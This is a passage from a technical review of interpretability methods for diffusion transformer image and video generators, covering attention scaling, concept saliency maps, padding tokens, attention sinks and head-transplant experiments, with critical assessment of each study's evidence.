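Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, carried out an intervention of this kind on all text tokens together. They start from the same dilution as the arithmetic above. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, FLUX.1 has eight image tokens for every text position, and the image tokens dominate the denominator of the softmax. They argue that this suppresses the influence of the prompt, and that it matters most in the early steps, when the layout forms. Their remedy, TACA (temperature-adjusted cross-modal attention), multiplies the logits between image queries and text keys by a factor $\gamma$:

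$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in\text{text}} e^{\gamma s_{ik}} + \sum_{k\in\text{image}} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad j \in \text{text}$$

TACA sets $\gamma$ to 1.2 for the first 10% of the steps and to 1 afterwards. In the worked example, the higher value raises the weight on "white" from 1.9% to 3.4%. Text keys with negative logits lose weight, so TACA concentrates attention on the words with higher logits as well as favouring text over image.

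The dilution argument is a weaker explanation than it looks for why models miss parts of a prompt, because training can compensate for the token count. Raising all text logits by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ would give the 512 text positions the same total weight as the 4,096 image tokens. Lv and colleagues measured lower attention to text in the MM-DiT than in ordinary cross-attention, averaged over 50 samples. That result was almost guaranteed, because cross-attention weights on text sum to one by construction.

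The intervention is better evidence. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for attributes and relations between objects, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.207 to 0.241 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.209 to 0.268 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Colour in FLUX.1-dev improved less, from 0.768 to 0.784, and non-spatial relations hardly moved. These models had also received light fine-tuning (LoRA), because the changed attention alone sometimes produced artefacts such as a bowl floating in the air. Fine-tuning without TACA served as the control, on 100 prompts per category:

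| FLUX.1-dev | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.798 | 0.591 | 0.755 | 0.193 |
| fine-tuning only | 0.805 | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.187 |
| TACA, $\gamma=1.2$ | 0.839 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.207 |
| TACA, $\gamma=1.3$ | 0.787 | 0.650 | 0.766 | 0.225 |

Fine-tuning alone changed little, so the attention weights probably account for most of the gain. With one fixed random seed and 100 prompts, the smaller differences could be chance. More weight on text isn't always better, since colour results at $\gamma=1.3$ were worse than the unchanged model's. The main limitation is that the factor applies to every text position, including padding. The experiment therefore shows that attention to the text as a whole affects whether the image matches the prompt, but not which words were responsible.

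## Saliency maps for named concepts

An MM-DiT's attention maps cover only the words in the prompt, so "a stop sign" gives no map for "red", and adding that word would change the image. ConceptAttention, which Helbling and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, avoids this by running extra words through the network alongside the prompt. Information flows from the image to these words but not back, so they don't change the image. The method scores every image patch for each extra word.

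### How ConceptAttention works

The user lists some concepts, each of them a single T5 token, such as "sign" and "sky". (A word like "panda", which T5 splits into three tokens, would not qualify as it stands.) T5 encodes each concept, and the resulting vectors form a third stream beside the text and the image. In every double-stream block, this stream uses the weights that the model learned for the prompt. If $c$ is the matrix of concept vectors entering a block, after normalisation, then

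$$q_c = c\,Q_p, \qquad k_c = c\,K_p, \qquad v_c = c\,V_p$$

The concepts attend to the image patches and to one another:

$$o_c = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_c\,[k_x;\,k_c]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[v_x;\,v_c]$$

Meanwhile the image and prompt tokens carry out their usual joint attention, in which the concepts' keys and values do not appear. The image therefore comes out exactly as it would have without the method. The concept vectors then go through the rest of the block, again with the text stream's weights:

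$$c \leftarrow c + \alpha_1\, P\,o_c, \qquad c \leftarrow c + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{LN}(c)+\beta\big)$$

Here $P$ is the projection after attention, and the model computes $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the time and the pooled CLIP vector. The concepts never attend to the prompt's tokens, but some information about the prompt still reaches them through that vector and the image.

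To make the map, Helbling and colleagues compare the attention outputs of patches and concepts. The score of patch $i$ for concept $j$ in one block is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(o_{x,i}\cdot o_{c,j})}{\sum_{m}\exp(o_{x,i}\cdot o_{c,m})}$$

and the final map averages this over several blocks. The sum in the denominator runs over the user's concepts, so each patch's scores add up to one.

A toy case with two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. One patch lies on a sign and has the output $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the other lies on the sky and has $(0.5, 1.5)$. Suppose the concept "sign" puts 60% of its attention on the first patch, 10% on the second, 20% on itself and 10% on "sky". With the values $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ for the patches and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the concepts, its output is

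$$0.6\,(2,0)+0.1\,(0,2)+0.2\,(1,0)+0.1\,(0,1) = (1.4,\ 0.3)$$

If "sky" behaves as its mirror image, its output is $(0.3, 1.4)$, and the scores are:

| Patch | Dot product with "sign" | Dot product with "sky" | Score for "sign" | Score for "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the sign | 2.25 | 1.15 | 75% | 25% |
| on the sky | 1.15 | 2.25 | 25% | 75% |

These scores are not attention weights. No patch attends to "sign" at any point. Write $A$ for the patches' attention weights over image and prompt, and $B$ for the concepts' weights over image and concepts. Within one head, the dot product expands to

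$$o_{x,i}\cdot o_{c,j} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} A_{ia}\,B_{jb}\;(v_a\cdot v_b)$$

A patch's saliency score for a concept is large when the two have gathered similar values, for instance because both attend to the same part of the image. The word determines which parts of the image the concept attends to, and much of the resulting vector then comes from the image itself.

### Segmentation as a test

Helbling and colleagues measured how well the maps match annotated outlines of objects in photographs. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise, ran it through FLUX.1[schnell] and averaged the maps from the last 10 double-stream blocks. They report 18 such blocks, but other descriptions of FLUX.1 give 19. The difference may come from numbering the blocks 0 to 18. It has little effect on the results, but leaves some doubt about which 10 blocks to use when repeating the experiment.

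The first dataset, ImageNet-Segmentation, has 4,276 images from 445 categories, most with one central object. Each image's concept list contained a simplified name for the correct class, such as "dog" for "Maltese dog", and some fixed background words, such as "grass" and "sky". Every patch that scored above the map's mean counted as part of the object. PascalVOC, another collection of annotated photographs, supplied 930 images with a single class and 1,449 for testing whether the maps could tell several classes apart. In the multi-class test, each patch was assigned to the concept with the highest score.

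The main measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the prediction and the outline divided by the total area they cover. DINO, in the table below, is a vision network trained without text. TextSpan expresses CLIP's image patches in terms of words.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (FLUX.1) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
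| attention weights (FLUX.1) | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM (SDXL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 64.33 | – |
| TextSpan (CLIP) | 54.50 | 56.24 | 38.10 |

ConceptAttention scores highest in every column, but the columns test different things. ImageNet-Segmentation pictures have one central object, so a method can do well by finding the foreground, whatever the user asked for. DINO's map doesn't depend on a word, yet it is only 1.6 points behind on that dataset. The multi-class column is better evidence that the maps follow the concept, and ConceptAttention's score there is nearly twice that of FLUX.1's attention weights.

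ConceptAttention's lead in the single-class tests probably comes partly from the cut-off at the mean. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 90.19 for ConceptAttention and 89.08 for the attention weights on single-class PascalVOC. Both methods therefore rank the patches almost equally well, although their mIoU differs by more than 21 points. A user who views the maps as heat maps, without a cut-off, may notice less improvement than they would expect from the mIoU.

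### What makes the maps work

Ablations on ImageNet-Segmentation show which parts of the method matter. Patches can be compared with concepts using queries and keys (which gives attention maps), value vectors, or attention outputs, each with or without the softmax over concepts.

| Vectors compared | mIoU without softmax | mIoU with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| queries and keys | 49.91 | 59.90 |
| values | 29.81 | 29.68 |
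| attention outputs | 64.95 | 71.04 |

Queries and keys score 59.90, the same as FLUX.1's attention weights in the main comparison. ConceptAttention's advantage over those weights therefore comes from using the output space, and the attention baseline seems to have used the concept stream too. Values are nearly useless for locating anything, even though the outputs are weighted sums of them, so the alignment between word and patch must arise when attention combines the values.

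Another ablation varied what the concepts attend to. The mIoU was 35.72 with no attention, when a concept vector goes through the blocks without receiving information from the image. It was 34.85 with attention among the concepts alone, 61.96 with attention to the image alone, and 71.04 with both. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention among the concepts lets them move apart and avoid redundancy. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but the size of the gain from adding this attention to image attention makes it clear that one concept's map depends on which others are in the list.

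Deeper blocks gave better maps than early ones, and combining all blocks beat using any single one. This agrees fairly well with Shin and colleagues' ranking from the blurred attention maps of FLUX.1-dev.

Segmentation scores were highest in the middle of the noise schedule, at timestep 500 of 1,000, rather than at the clean end, where the photograph is easiest to see. A likely reason is that an almost clean image requires little further denoising, so the model uses less information about what the objects are. Since the timestep was chosen using these scores, ConceptAttention may have a small advantage over baselines without such tuning.

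### From segmenting well to explaining generation

The method prevents a concept token from having any influence on the image, even when the concept is also a word in the prompt. The concept "white" and the prompt token "white" start from similar vectors, but only the prompt token's text state mixes with the rest of the prompt and acts on the patches. A map for "white" shows which patches resemble the concept token rather than the prompt token.

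The benchmark uses noisy photographs rather than generated images, so if a photograph contains a dog, no prompt put it there. A high score shows that the network recognises the dog while removing noise. Similarly, for an image generated from "a stop sign", a clear map for "red" would show that the patches carry redness, but not how it got there.

A good segmentation score can even be evidence that a map shows influence inaccurately, because the benchmark gives higher scores to maps that stop at the object's edge, and influence often extends past it. In the shovel experiment by Tang and colleagues, a correct map of the adjective's influence would have to cover the shed too, so it would score lower than an outline of the shovel.

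The softmax also causes a problem because it splits each patch's score among the concepts the user supplies. Adding "board" to the toy example, with the same output as "sign", lowers the first patch's score for "sign" from 75% to 43%, even though the model and picture are unchanged. (In practice the outputs would also shift a little, since concepts attend to one another.) "White" and "sign" would likewise split the score of a patch that is clearly both. If the user supplies only one concept, every patch scores 100% for it.

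The maps also leave out the single-stream blocks, although a concept stream could in principle pass through them. A patch that doesn't represent a concept in the double-stream blocks may still come to represent it in the single-stream blocks.

The maps show that halfway through the noise schedule, across thousands of photographs, the attention outputs of the patches on a dog are more similar to the output for "dog" than to those for the other listed words. A trained probe can't have introduced this similarity, because the method doesn't use one. The text and image weights evidently produce outputs with some directions in common, as they must for words to affect patches at all. It is less certain how much of the similarity comes from the word, because the concept vector takes in image content and locates very little without it.

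To test whether a map shows where a word influences a generated image, one could remove "white" from the prompt, keep the noise fixed, and check whether the image changes most where the map for "white" was brightest. Helbling and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it remains open how often their maps match the regions a word affects.

### Maps for concepts that are not there

A map for an absent concept can look as convincing as one for a concept in the image. Suppose the user in the toy example lists "giraffe" and "sky", and "giraffe" has the output $(0.9, 0.2)$. Its dot product with the sign patch is 1.45, well below the 2.25 for "sign" but above the 1.15 for "sky". "Giraffe" therefore gets 57% of the weight on the sign and 18% on the sky, and a threshold at the mean would segment the sign as a giraffe.

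Here the problem comes from the softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues identify another cause, which is that overlap between text embeddings leaves a "ghost" of the dog's map in the map for "cat". They checked this on real maps by correlating the similarity of two words with the strength of the false map. The correlation was positive for all five attribution methods they tried, ranging from 0.18 to 0.35, with 0.29 for DAAM. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.29 means that similarity accounts for about 8% of the variation. Their claim that the angle between the embeddings directly controls hallucination is much stronger than this evidence supports.

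Their correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), removes from the query whatever it shares with a set of distractors. Let $a$ be the unit-length embedding of the query. The method picks the distractor most similar to $a$, subtracts the shared part, picks the distractor most similar to what is left, and so on. If the columns of $D$ are the distractors chosen so far, the remainder after each round is

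$$r = a - D\,(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}a$$

which is at right angles to all of them. The normalised $r$ then replaces $a$ in the attribution method. With "dog" as the only distractor for "cat" and a cosine of 0.59 between them, $r$ is the cat vector minus 0.59 times the dog vector, and it keeps 81% of the original length. For DAAM, the projection acts on the key vectors in each layer and head, before the softmax.

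The main version uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to generate 40 distractors per concept: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scenes, and 10 broader or narrower terms. A filter drops those closest to the query, since removing a synonym would remove the concept itself. When Bilgiç and colleagues let synonyms from the dictionary WordNet through the filter, mIoU fell by 1.33 points on average.

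OSP was tested on ImageNet-Segmentation with the classifiers CLIP and SigLIP and with DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2. Each image had two maps, one for the correct class and one for an absent class. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how reliably the object's pixels in the correct-class map score above that map's other pixels and every pixel in the absent-class map.

| | Before OSP | After OSP |
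|---|---|---|
| DAAM: mIoU, concept present | 65.71 | 66.34 |
| DAAM: mIoU, concept absent | 59.49 | 59.03 |
| DAAM: AUROC | 83.07 | 85.48 |
| average of nine set-ups: mIoU, concept present | 48.20 | 51.61 |
| average of nine set-ups: mIoU, concept absent | 40.12 | 40.27 |
| average of nine set-ups: AUROC | 70.65 | 75.52 |

Before correction, DAAM's map for a word unrelated to the picture matched the object's outline almost as well as the map for the right word. OSP hardly changes this, and across the nine set-ups the overlap for absent concepts rises slightly. The higher AUROC is compatible with that, since a false map can become fainter but keep its shape, and a threshold relative to the map's own brightness would hide the fading. But the results don't support the paper's statement that the projection eliminates ghost signals by construction.

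The gains also vary. AttentionCAM's AUROC on CLIP rose from 52.68 to 67.73, but LeGrad got worse on both CLIP and SigLIP when the distractors were the names of the other ImageNet classes. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw corrected maps were better at guessing which class the map was for, and they reported more confidence and trust. The corrected maps are therefore easier to read, but this doesn't establish that they represent the model accurately.

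Bilgiç and colleagues did not test OSP on an MM-DiT or on ConceptAttention, but part of their argument still applies. Before the softmax, ConceptAttention's score $o_{x,i}\cdot o_{c,j}$ is linear in the concept's output. If the output for "cat" has a component along the output for "dog", the scores for "cat" therefore contain a scaled copy of the scores for "dog". The relevant overlap is between the outputs inside the network, after each concept has taken in information from the image. The angle between the concepts' T5 encodings may be a poor predictor of that overlap.

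Adding likely distractors to the concept list is an easy precaution, since it allows patches showing a dog to be assigned to "dog". Any component that all the concepts share adds the same amount to each of a patch's scores and cancels in the softmax, which may be one reason the softmax helps. The raw dot products are also worth checking, because they would show that the sign was assigned to "giraffe" despite a weak match.

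### Later methods and motion in video

Dropping the softmax is one of the aims of Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*. Their method, GramCol, uses the concept only to choose a patch. It finds the patch whose query best matches the concept's key, then scores all other patches by how similar their attention outputs are to the output of that one:

$$s = \arg\max_i\; q_{x,i}\cdot k_c, \qquad \mathrm{GramCol}_i = o_{x,i}\cdot o_{x,s}$$

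In a test on annotated videos, the patch GramCol chose lay on the right object about 95% of the time. GramCol compares patches only with each other, so its map for one concept doesn't depend on any other concepts. On VSPW, a video segmentation benchmark with 124 object classes, GramCol reached an mIoU of 28.9 with the video model CogVideoX-5B, compared with 25.0 for ConceptAttention and 16.8 for attention maps. ConceptAttention's segmentations were steadier from frame to frame, however. A map can improve when a patch replaces the word's vector, which supports the suspicion that ConceptAttention also works largely by comparing the image with itself.

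For motion words such as "walking", Jun and colleagues add a step that keeps only the five attention heads per block whose outputs differ most between frames. The language model o3-pro, from OpenAI, rated the resulting maps 0.62 out of 1 on CogVideoX-5B, against 0.45 for ConceptAttention. Its ratings correlated with those of human observers at 0.75 overall, but only at 0.44 for timing, the property that sets motion apart from objects. The supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (2026) reports that maps from the earliest denoising steps showed shapes like watermarks that the video did not contain. Evidence that the verb influences the motion has to come from a different experiment and model. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the verb's embedding in the cross-attention of Wan2.1 weakened five of six motions, most of all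 "push", and left "punch" about as strong as before.

*Seg4Diff* (2025), another segmentation method, returns to plain attention weights, taken from a single well-chosen block. It puts the names of the classes in a photograph into the prompt, averages the weights on the text-to-image path over the heads of the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, and assigns each patch to the class with the highest weight. It scores an mIoU of 89.2 on PascalVOC and 34.2 on ADE20K, a dataset of more complex scenes. With FLUX.1-dev, it scores 83.1 and 23.9.

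The 89.2 is not comparable with ConceptAttention's 51.39 on multi-class PascalVOC, because *Seg4Diff* leaves out the background class, which is often the hardest to separate, and gets its best results from a different model. Its main comparisons don't include ConceptAttention. Like the block rankings by Shin and colleagues, its results suggest that averaging over blocks weakens attention maps, so FLUX.1's attention weights could probably score higher than 59.90.

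In another *Seg4Diff* experiment, the text input consisted entirely of padding. Individual padding tokens still had attention maps that picked out coherent objects or parts of objects, and different positions specialised in different regions. Used as proposals for unsupervised segmentation, these maps scored 54.9 on PascalVOC in an evaluation that used the best match among them. A clean, object-shaped map therefore does not prove that a word's meaning produced it.

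The other experiment intervened on the model by blurring the attention from patches to text, one set of blocks at a time. In some blocks this produced images that no longer matched their prompts, while in others it had little effect. The sensitive blocks were those where text and image features aligned best. This is the most direct link so far between good maps and influence on the image, but the experiment tested whole blocks and all words at once, and the evidence is a set of example images. A block that matters for the prompt in general could still have a misleading map for "white".

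All these methods also assume that each word has its own vector. T5 makes this plausible for short, common words. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* describes a case where the assumption fails. The video model SANA-Video uses a language model as its text encoder and puts long instructions before the prompt, and Jun and colleagues could not tell which text vector belonged to which word. Qwen-Image has a similar design, so anyone making a map for "white" there would first have to find its position in the text sequence.

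## Which text tokens carry a concept

Both the text encoder and the transformer can mix a concept such as "white" into other tokens, so tokens other than the word itself may carry some or all of the concept. Researchers can test this by overwriting positions that spell no word, such as the padding in FLUX.1 and the chat markers in Qwen-Image, which leaves every word of the prompt in place.

### Padding tokens

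Text-to-image pipelines fill short prompts up to a fixed length with padding tokens. Language models mask their padding so that it has no effect, but image generators can use it like any other text. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether they do. They encoded each prompt with its padding, and separately encoded a sequence of nothing but padding. The vectors from the second sequence, "clean" padding, contain nothing about the prompt but are still a kind of input that the model has seen. For a prompt of $k$ tokens in a sequence of $N$, they built two mixed encodings:

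$$c^{\text{words}} = [\,c^{\text{full}}_{1\ldots k},\ c^{\text{clean}}_{k+1\ldots N}\,], \qquad c^{\text{pads}} = [\,c^{\text{clean}}_{1\ldots k},\ c^{\text{full}}_{k+1\ldots N}\,]$$

They generated 5,000 images from each encoding with six models, using 500 prompts and ten noise samples per prompt. For the five models with published values, the table gives the kernel inception distance (KID) between these images and those from the full encoding. A lower KID means the two sets of images are more similar.

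| Model | Text encoder | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| LDM | trained with the generator | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted to the generator | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, the padding encodings make almost no difference. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects a language model to a U-Net, the padding reproduces the original images better than the words do. Most of the information is in the padding closest to the prompt. On its own, the first fifth of the padding positions gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

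A frozen encoder can still carry a concept in a token other than the word that names it. When Toker and colleagues replaced every token vector in SDXL except that of CLIP's end-of-text marker, the CLIP score fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. CLIP's training compares this one vector with the image, so the vector has to summarise the whole caption.

Toker and colleagues next tested whether information enters the padding later, inside FLUX.1. They ran the prompt and an all-padding input side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they overwrote some of the prompt run's text states with those from the all-padding run.

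| Text states kept from the prompt's run | CLIP similarity to the original image | CLIP score with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| words | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| first fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| none | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The padding states alone close about half of the gap between no prompt and the full prompt. Since the encodings of the same tokens were nearly useless in FLUX.1, this information must have entered the padding states inside the transformer. It could come from the words or from the partly formed image. The example images fit the image as the source somewhat better. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding gave a cosy style but a poor match with the prompt as a whole. The object-shaped attention maps of padding tokens in *Seg4Diff* also fit the image better, because the text input there had no words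 to copy from.

Images generated from the prompt's words alone get the same CLIP score for matching the prompt (0.33) as images generated with padding included, but padding does affect details of the picture. Toker and colleagues compare the padding states to registers, which are spare positions where a network stores information for later use. They extend this conclusion to Stable Diffusion 3, but their scores for the diffusion stage cover only FLUX.1.

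### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains. In language models, the first token is often a sink, probably because a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention weight somewhere. If the sink has a short value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the output. A sink may be a place to discard attention, a store of useful information, or both.

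Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 by averaging each token's column of the attention matrix over all $N$ queries:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}$$

Wu and Summa recorded the $k$ tokens with the highest $m_j$ in each head at each denoising step as sinks. In block 12, the strongest sink received 9.5% of the attention on average, compared with 1.9% in block 6 and 5.1% in block 18. An equal share would be about 0.02% in a sequence of 4,429 tokens. Of 48,000 recorded sinks, 47,999 were text tokens. The measure favours this result, since most queries come from image tokens, but the imbalance is still striking. They did not determine which text tokens these were, so some could be words such as "white".

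To remove a sink, they subtracted 10,000 from its logits, which brought its weight to nearly zero. They did this for 553 GenEval prompts with the noise held fixed. Removing the top sink of every head in block 12 changed the CLIP score by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. Removing these sinks from blocks 6, 12 and 18 together also had no measurable effect on the score. A separate check with a visual question-answering model also found no loss.

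The images themselves changed a good deal. Removing one sink per head in block 12 gave an LPIPS (perceptual distance) of 0.19, and removing five gave 0.31. In a smaller test on 64 images, Wu and Summa masked the same token in all heads, which gave a distance of 0.347 for the top sink and 0.053 for a random token. They call the effect specific to sinks, but the comparison matches the number of tokens and not the attention removed, and a random token usually receives very little attention. With ten or more tokens masked, the images also scored lower after sink masking than after random masking on HPS-v2, a learned model of human preferences, while the CLIP score stayed flat.

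Masking a sink also shifts its attention weight to the remaining tokens. If a head has 10% of its weight on the sink, the other weights grow by a ninth. If it has 99.8% there, they grow 500-fold, and a head that contributed almost nothing may contribute a lot. A change in the image therefore doesn't prove that the sink held information.

The experiment makes it unlikely that one dominant token in these blocks is necessary for the overall match between prompt and image. It doesn't rule out that a sink carries a concept, because other tokens may hold copies of the concept and the remaining blocks can still use the sink. CLIP score also measures individual attributes only coarsely, and Wu and Summa used GenEval's prompts but not its object detector.

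### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

In Qwen-Image, the positions without words are the five closing markers of the chat template ("template tokens"). Li and colleagues measured how much image tokens attend to them, averaged over blocks, heads and denoising steps.

| Prompts | Mean number of prompt tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token | Heads, blocks and steps where the template gets more in total |
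|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times | 89% |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed) | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times | 12% |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times | 22% |

On long prompts, the words receive more total attention simply because there are many of them, and the per-token ratio stays about the same. On GenEval, the marker that closes the user's turn is the most attended text token in 54% of cases.

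These shares cover only attention that goes to text. On GenEval, image tokens direct 19% of their total attention to the template, 4.6% to the words and most of the rest to other image tokens. Attention to a template token is almost zero in the first block, reaches half its later level at block 11 and peaks around block 20 of 60. Li and colleagues argue that the sink must therefore form inside the transformer, since an unusual input vector would attract attention from the start.

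The template tokens come after the prompt, so their encodings could summarize it, as CLIP's end-of-text marker does. Li and colleagues tested this by combining the words of one prompt with the template vectors of another. The images still showed the object named by the words. If the template vectors had contained a strong summary, the other prompt's object should have influenced the images at least somewhat.

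They also averaged the template vectors over 100 GenEval prompts and used the average with 40 other prompts. The similarity between the new and original images, measured with the vision network DINOv3, had a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93. In a few cases the object, its number or its attributes changed, sometimes drastically. Some of these images became portraits of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance mostly restored the intended object. So the template encodings contribute a little, which matters when the prompt's influence is weak.

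### Transplanting heads from a banana to an apple

The averaged template shows that these tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the transformer, but Li and colleagues claim that they come to hold the object's identity inside it, as "implicit semantic registers". Their first evidence is a transplant between two runs, one prompted with "An apple" and the other with "A banana". They used a version of Qwen-Image-2512 distilled to two denoising steps, but ran only one.

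The model has 60 blocks of 24 heads each, 1,440 in total. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly image tokens attend to the prompt's words. They then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend most to the words, no banana appeared, and the image drifted towards the default portrait. When they started from the other end of the ranking, the apple became a banana once they had copied about 18% of the heads, or roughly 260. Other pairs of prompts gave the same result.

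This is good evidence that a head's attention to words is a poor guide to its effect on the object. It is much weaker evidence about template tokens, because the ranking mixes two kinds of heads. Suppose two heads divide the attention of image tokens as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Words | Template | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| head A | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| head B | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Both heads come early in the successful order. Copying head B puts queries, keys and values from the banana's image tokens directly into the apple run, so a banana could appear even if the template contributed nothing. Li and colleagues report that removing a group of heads like head B breaks the picture into incoherent patches.

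In an appendix experiment, Li and colleagues copy the queries, keys and values of all template tokens from the banana run, block by block, and leave the image tokens unchanged. The apple soon disappears, but no banana replaces it, and the image moves towards the portrait. When they copy the word tokens instead, the apple remains until nearly all blocks have changed, and again no banana appears. The template states are therefore not sufficient to produce the object, and Li and colleagues accept that the words and especially the image tokens carry part of its identity. The template states may still encode "banana", since the failure to produce one could result from a conflict with image tokens that already represent an apple.

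The depth of the heads raises another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. Of the first 270 heads in the successful order, 89 are in blocks 1–10, and transplanting only these turns the apple into a banana. But image tokens attend little to the template in the earliest of these blocks, and their attention to it is still rising at block 10. Attention to the template is highest in blocks 11–50, yet transplanting only the 96 heads there leaves the apple almost unchanged. If the object's identity reached the image mainly through template tokens, we would expect these 96 heads to have the larger effect. Li and colleagues interpret the middle blocks as carrying an identity that earlier blocks have settled. This is possible, but image tokens could also carry the identity in those blocks.

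### Masking what the template tokens attend to

The masking experiment gives more direct evidence about the template tokens, because it changes only where they get their information. Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending either to the words or to the image, starting with the first block and adding blocks one at a time. The apple remained when the template tokens couldn't attend to the words. Blocking their attention to the image had little effect in the first block alone, but the apple disappeared once the mask covered the first two blocks.

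They infer that the concept moves between tokens in three stages. In the first block, image tokens pick up the concept "apple" from the word tokens. In the second, template tokens pick it up from the image tokens. In later blocks, image tokens repeatedly receive it back from the template tokens. This order makes sense because the image tokens are pure noise at the start of the single denoising step, so template tokens can't get any information about an apple from them until the prompt has acted on them.

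The mask affects only the attention of the template tokens, so the loss of the apple shows that their normal states are necessary in this setting. Those states might hold the apple's identity, or they might do a more general job that depends on image input, such as giving heads somewhere to discard their attention. The two masks also differ greatly in size, because "an apple" has only two word tokens while the image has thousands. A template token that cannot attend to any image tokens has to put all its weight on a handful of text tokens, which may produce states that never occurred in training.

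Two results are evidence against the explanation that the mask simply causes damage. Masking only the first block is just as severe but does little harm, and replacing the template encodings with an average rarely changes the object. A stronger test would give the template tokens access to the banana's image instead of the original. If the result moved towards a banana, the template states would have to carry the object's identity.

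The result is also limited because it comes from a single denoising step. In ordinary generation with 50 steps, the latent soon contains a visible apple. The image tokens then have content before the first block, so the template can take up "apple" from them without it first having to move there from the words. The three-stage route applies most clearly to the first step from pure noise, and its timing could differ in later steps.

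### Removing heads

Pruning tests whether attention heads are necessary, in longer runs and on many more prompts. Li and colleagues removed the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, including all their queries, keys, values and outputs. They did this only in the last 80% of the denoising steps, so removing $K$ heads saves $0.8K/1440$ of the computation in joint attention.

| Heads removed | Choice of heads | GenEval | Preference score (HPSv3) | Attention computation saved |
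|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 | 9.56 | 0% |
| 216 | most attention to words | 75.8 | 9.47 | 12.0% |
| 288 | most attention to words | 75.5 | 9.29 | 16.0% |
| 360 | most attention to words | 74.7 | 8.76 | 20.0% |
| 400 | most attention to words | 74.0 | 8.44 | 22.2% |
| 288 | most attention to template | 69.6 | 8.03 | 16.0% |
| 288 | random | 51.3 | 4.86 | 16.0% |

Removing a quarter of the attention heads lowers the GenEval score by only 1.4 points, but it does change the images, which have an LPIPS distance of 0.39 from the originals. The heads that attend to the template matter more than those that attend to the words, as Li and colleagues predicted.

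The random control complicates their interpretation. Removing random heads does far more damage than removing the heads that attend most to the template, so these template heads matter less than an average head at this stage. Random selection probably includes many image-to-image heads, which keep the image coherent. The table is therefore also compatible with a simpler explanation, that attention to any text matters less once the early steps have fixed the content.

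Li and colleagues left the early steps unpruned because those steps are more sensitive and settle the object's identity. This limits the conclusion about words in the same way. For "a white stop sign", the latent may already contain a white sign when pruning begins. The result supports removing word-reading heads late in generation to save computation, but Li and colleagues go too far in calling these heads "causally inert", because nobody has shown that the object would still appear if they were removed from the start.

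### Sinks in other models

Li and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on two other models with chat templates. FLUX.2, with 32 billion parameters, keeps its whole system message, so it has 33 template tokens. On GenEval, these receive 92% of the attention from image tokens to text, and 3.3 times as much per token as the words. In Krea-2-Turbo, a single-stream model with 12 billion parameters, the template receives 67% and the per-token ratio is 3.1. Transplanting heads, starting with those that attend least to the words, also changed the object in both models. Li and colleagues did not run the masking experiment on either model, so they did not replicate the strongest part of the argument.

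FLUX.2's main sinks, including the word "that" in the system message, come before the user's prompt. If each token in its language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in Qwen-Image's, the encodings of these sinks are the same for every prompt. They can then pick up information about an apple only inside the diffusion transformer.

Such sinks also form without a chat template. *TSGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a diffusion transformer trained on captions with a fixed layout of headings. Heading markers and separators, such as "#" and the line break, received more than 20 times the attention of an average token. Sinks apparently form on text that stays the same from caption to caption. When prompts were free-form and lacked these markers, image quality dropped and image tokens attended less to text early in denoising.

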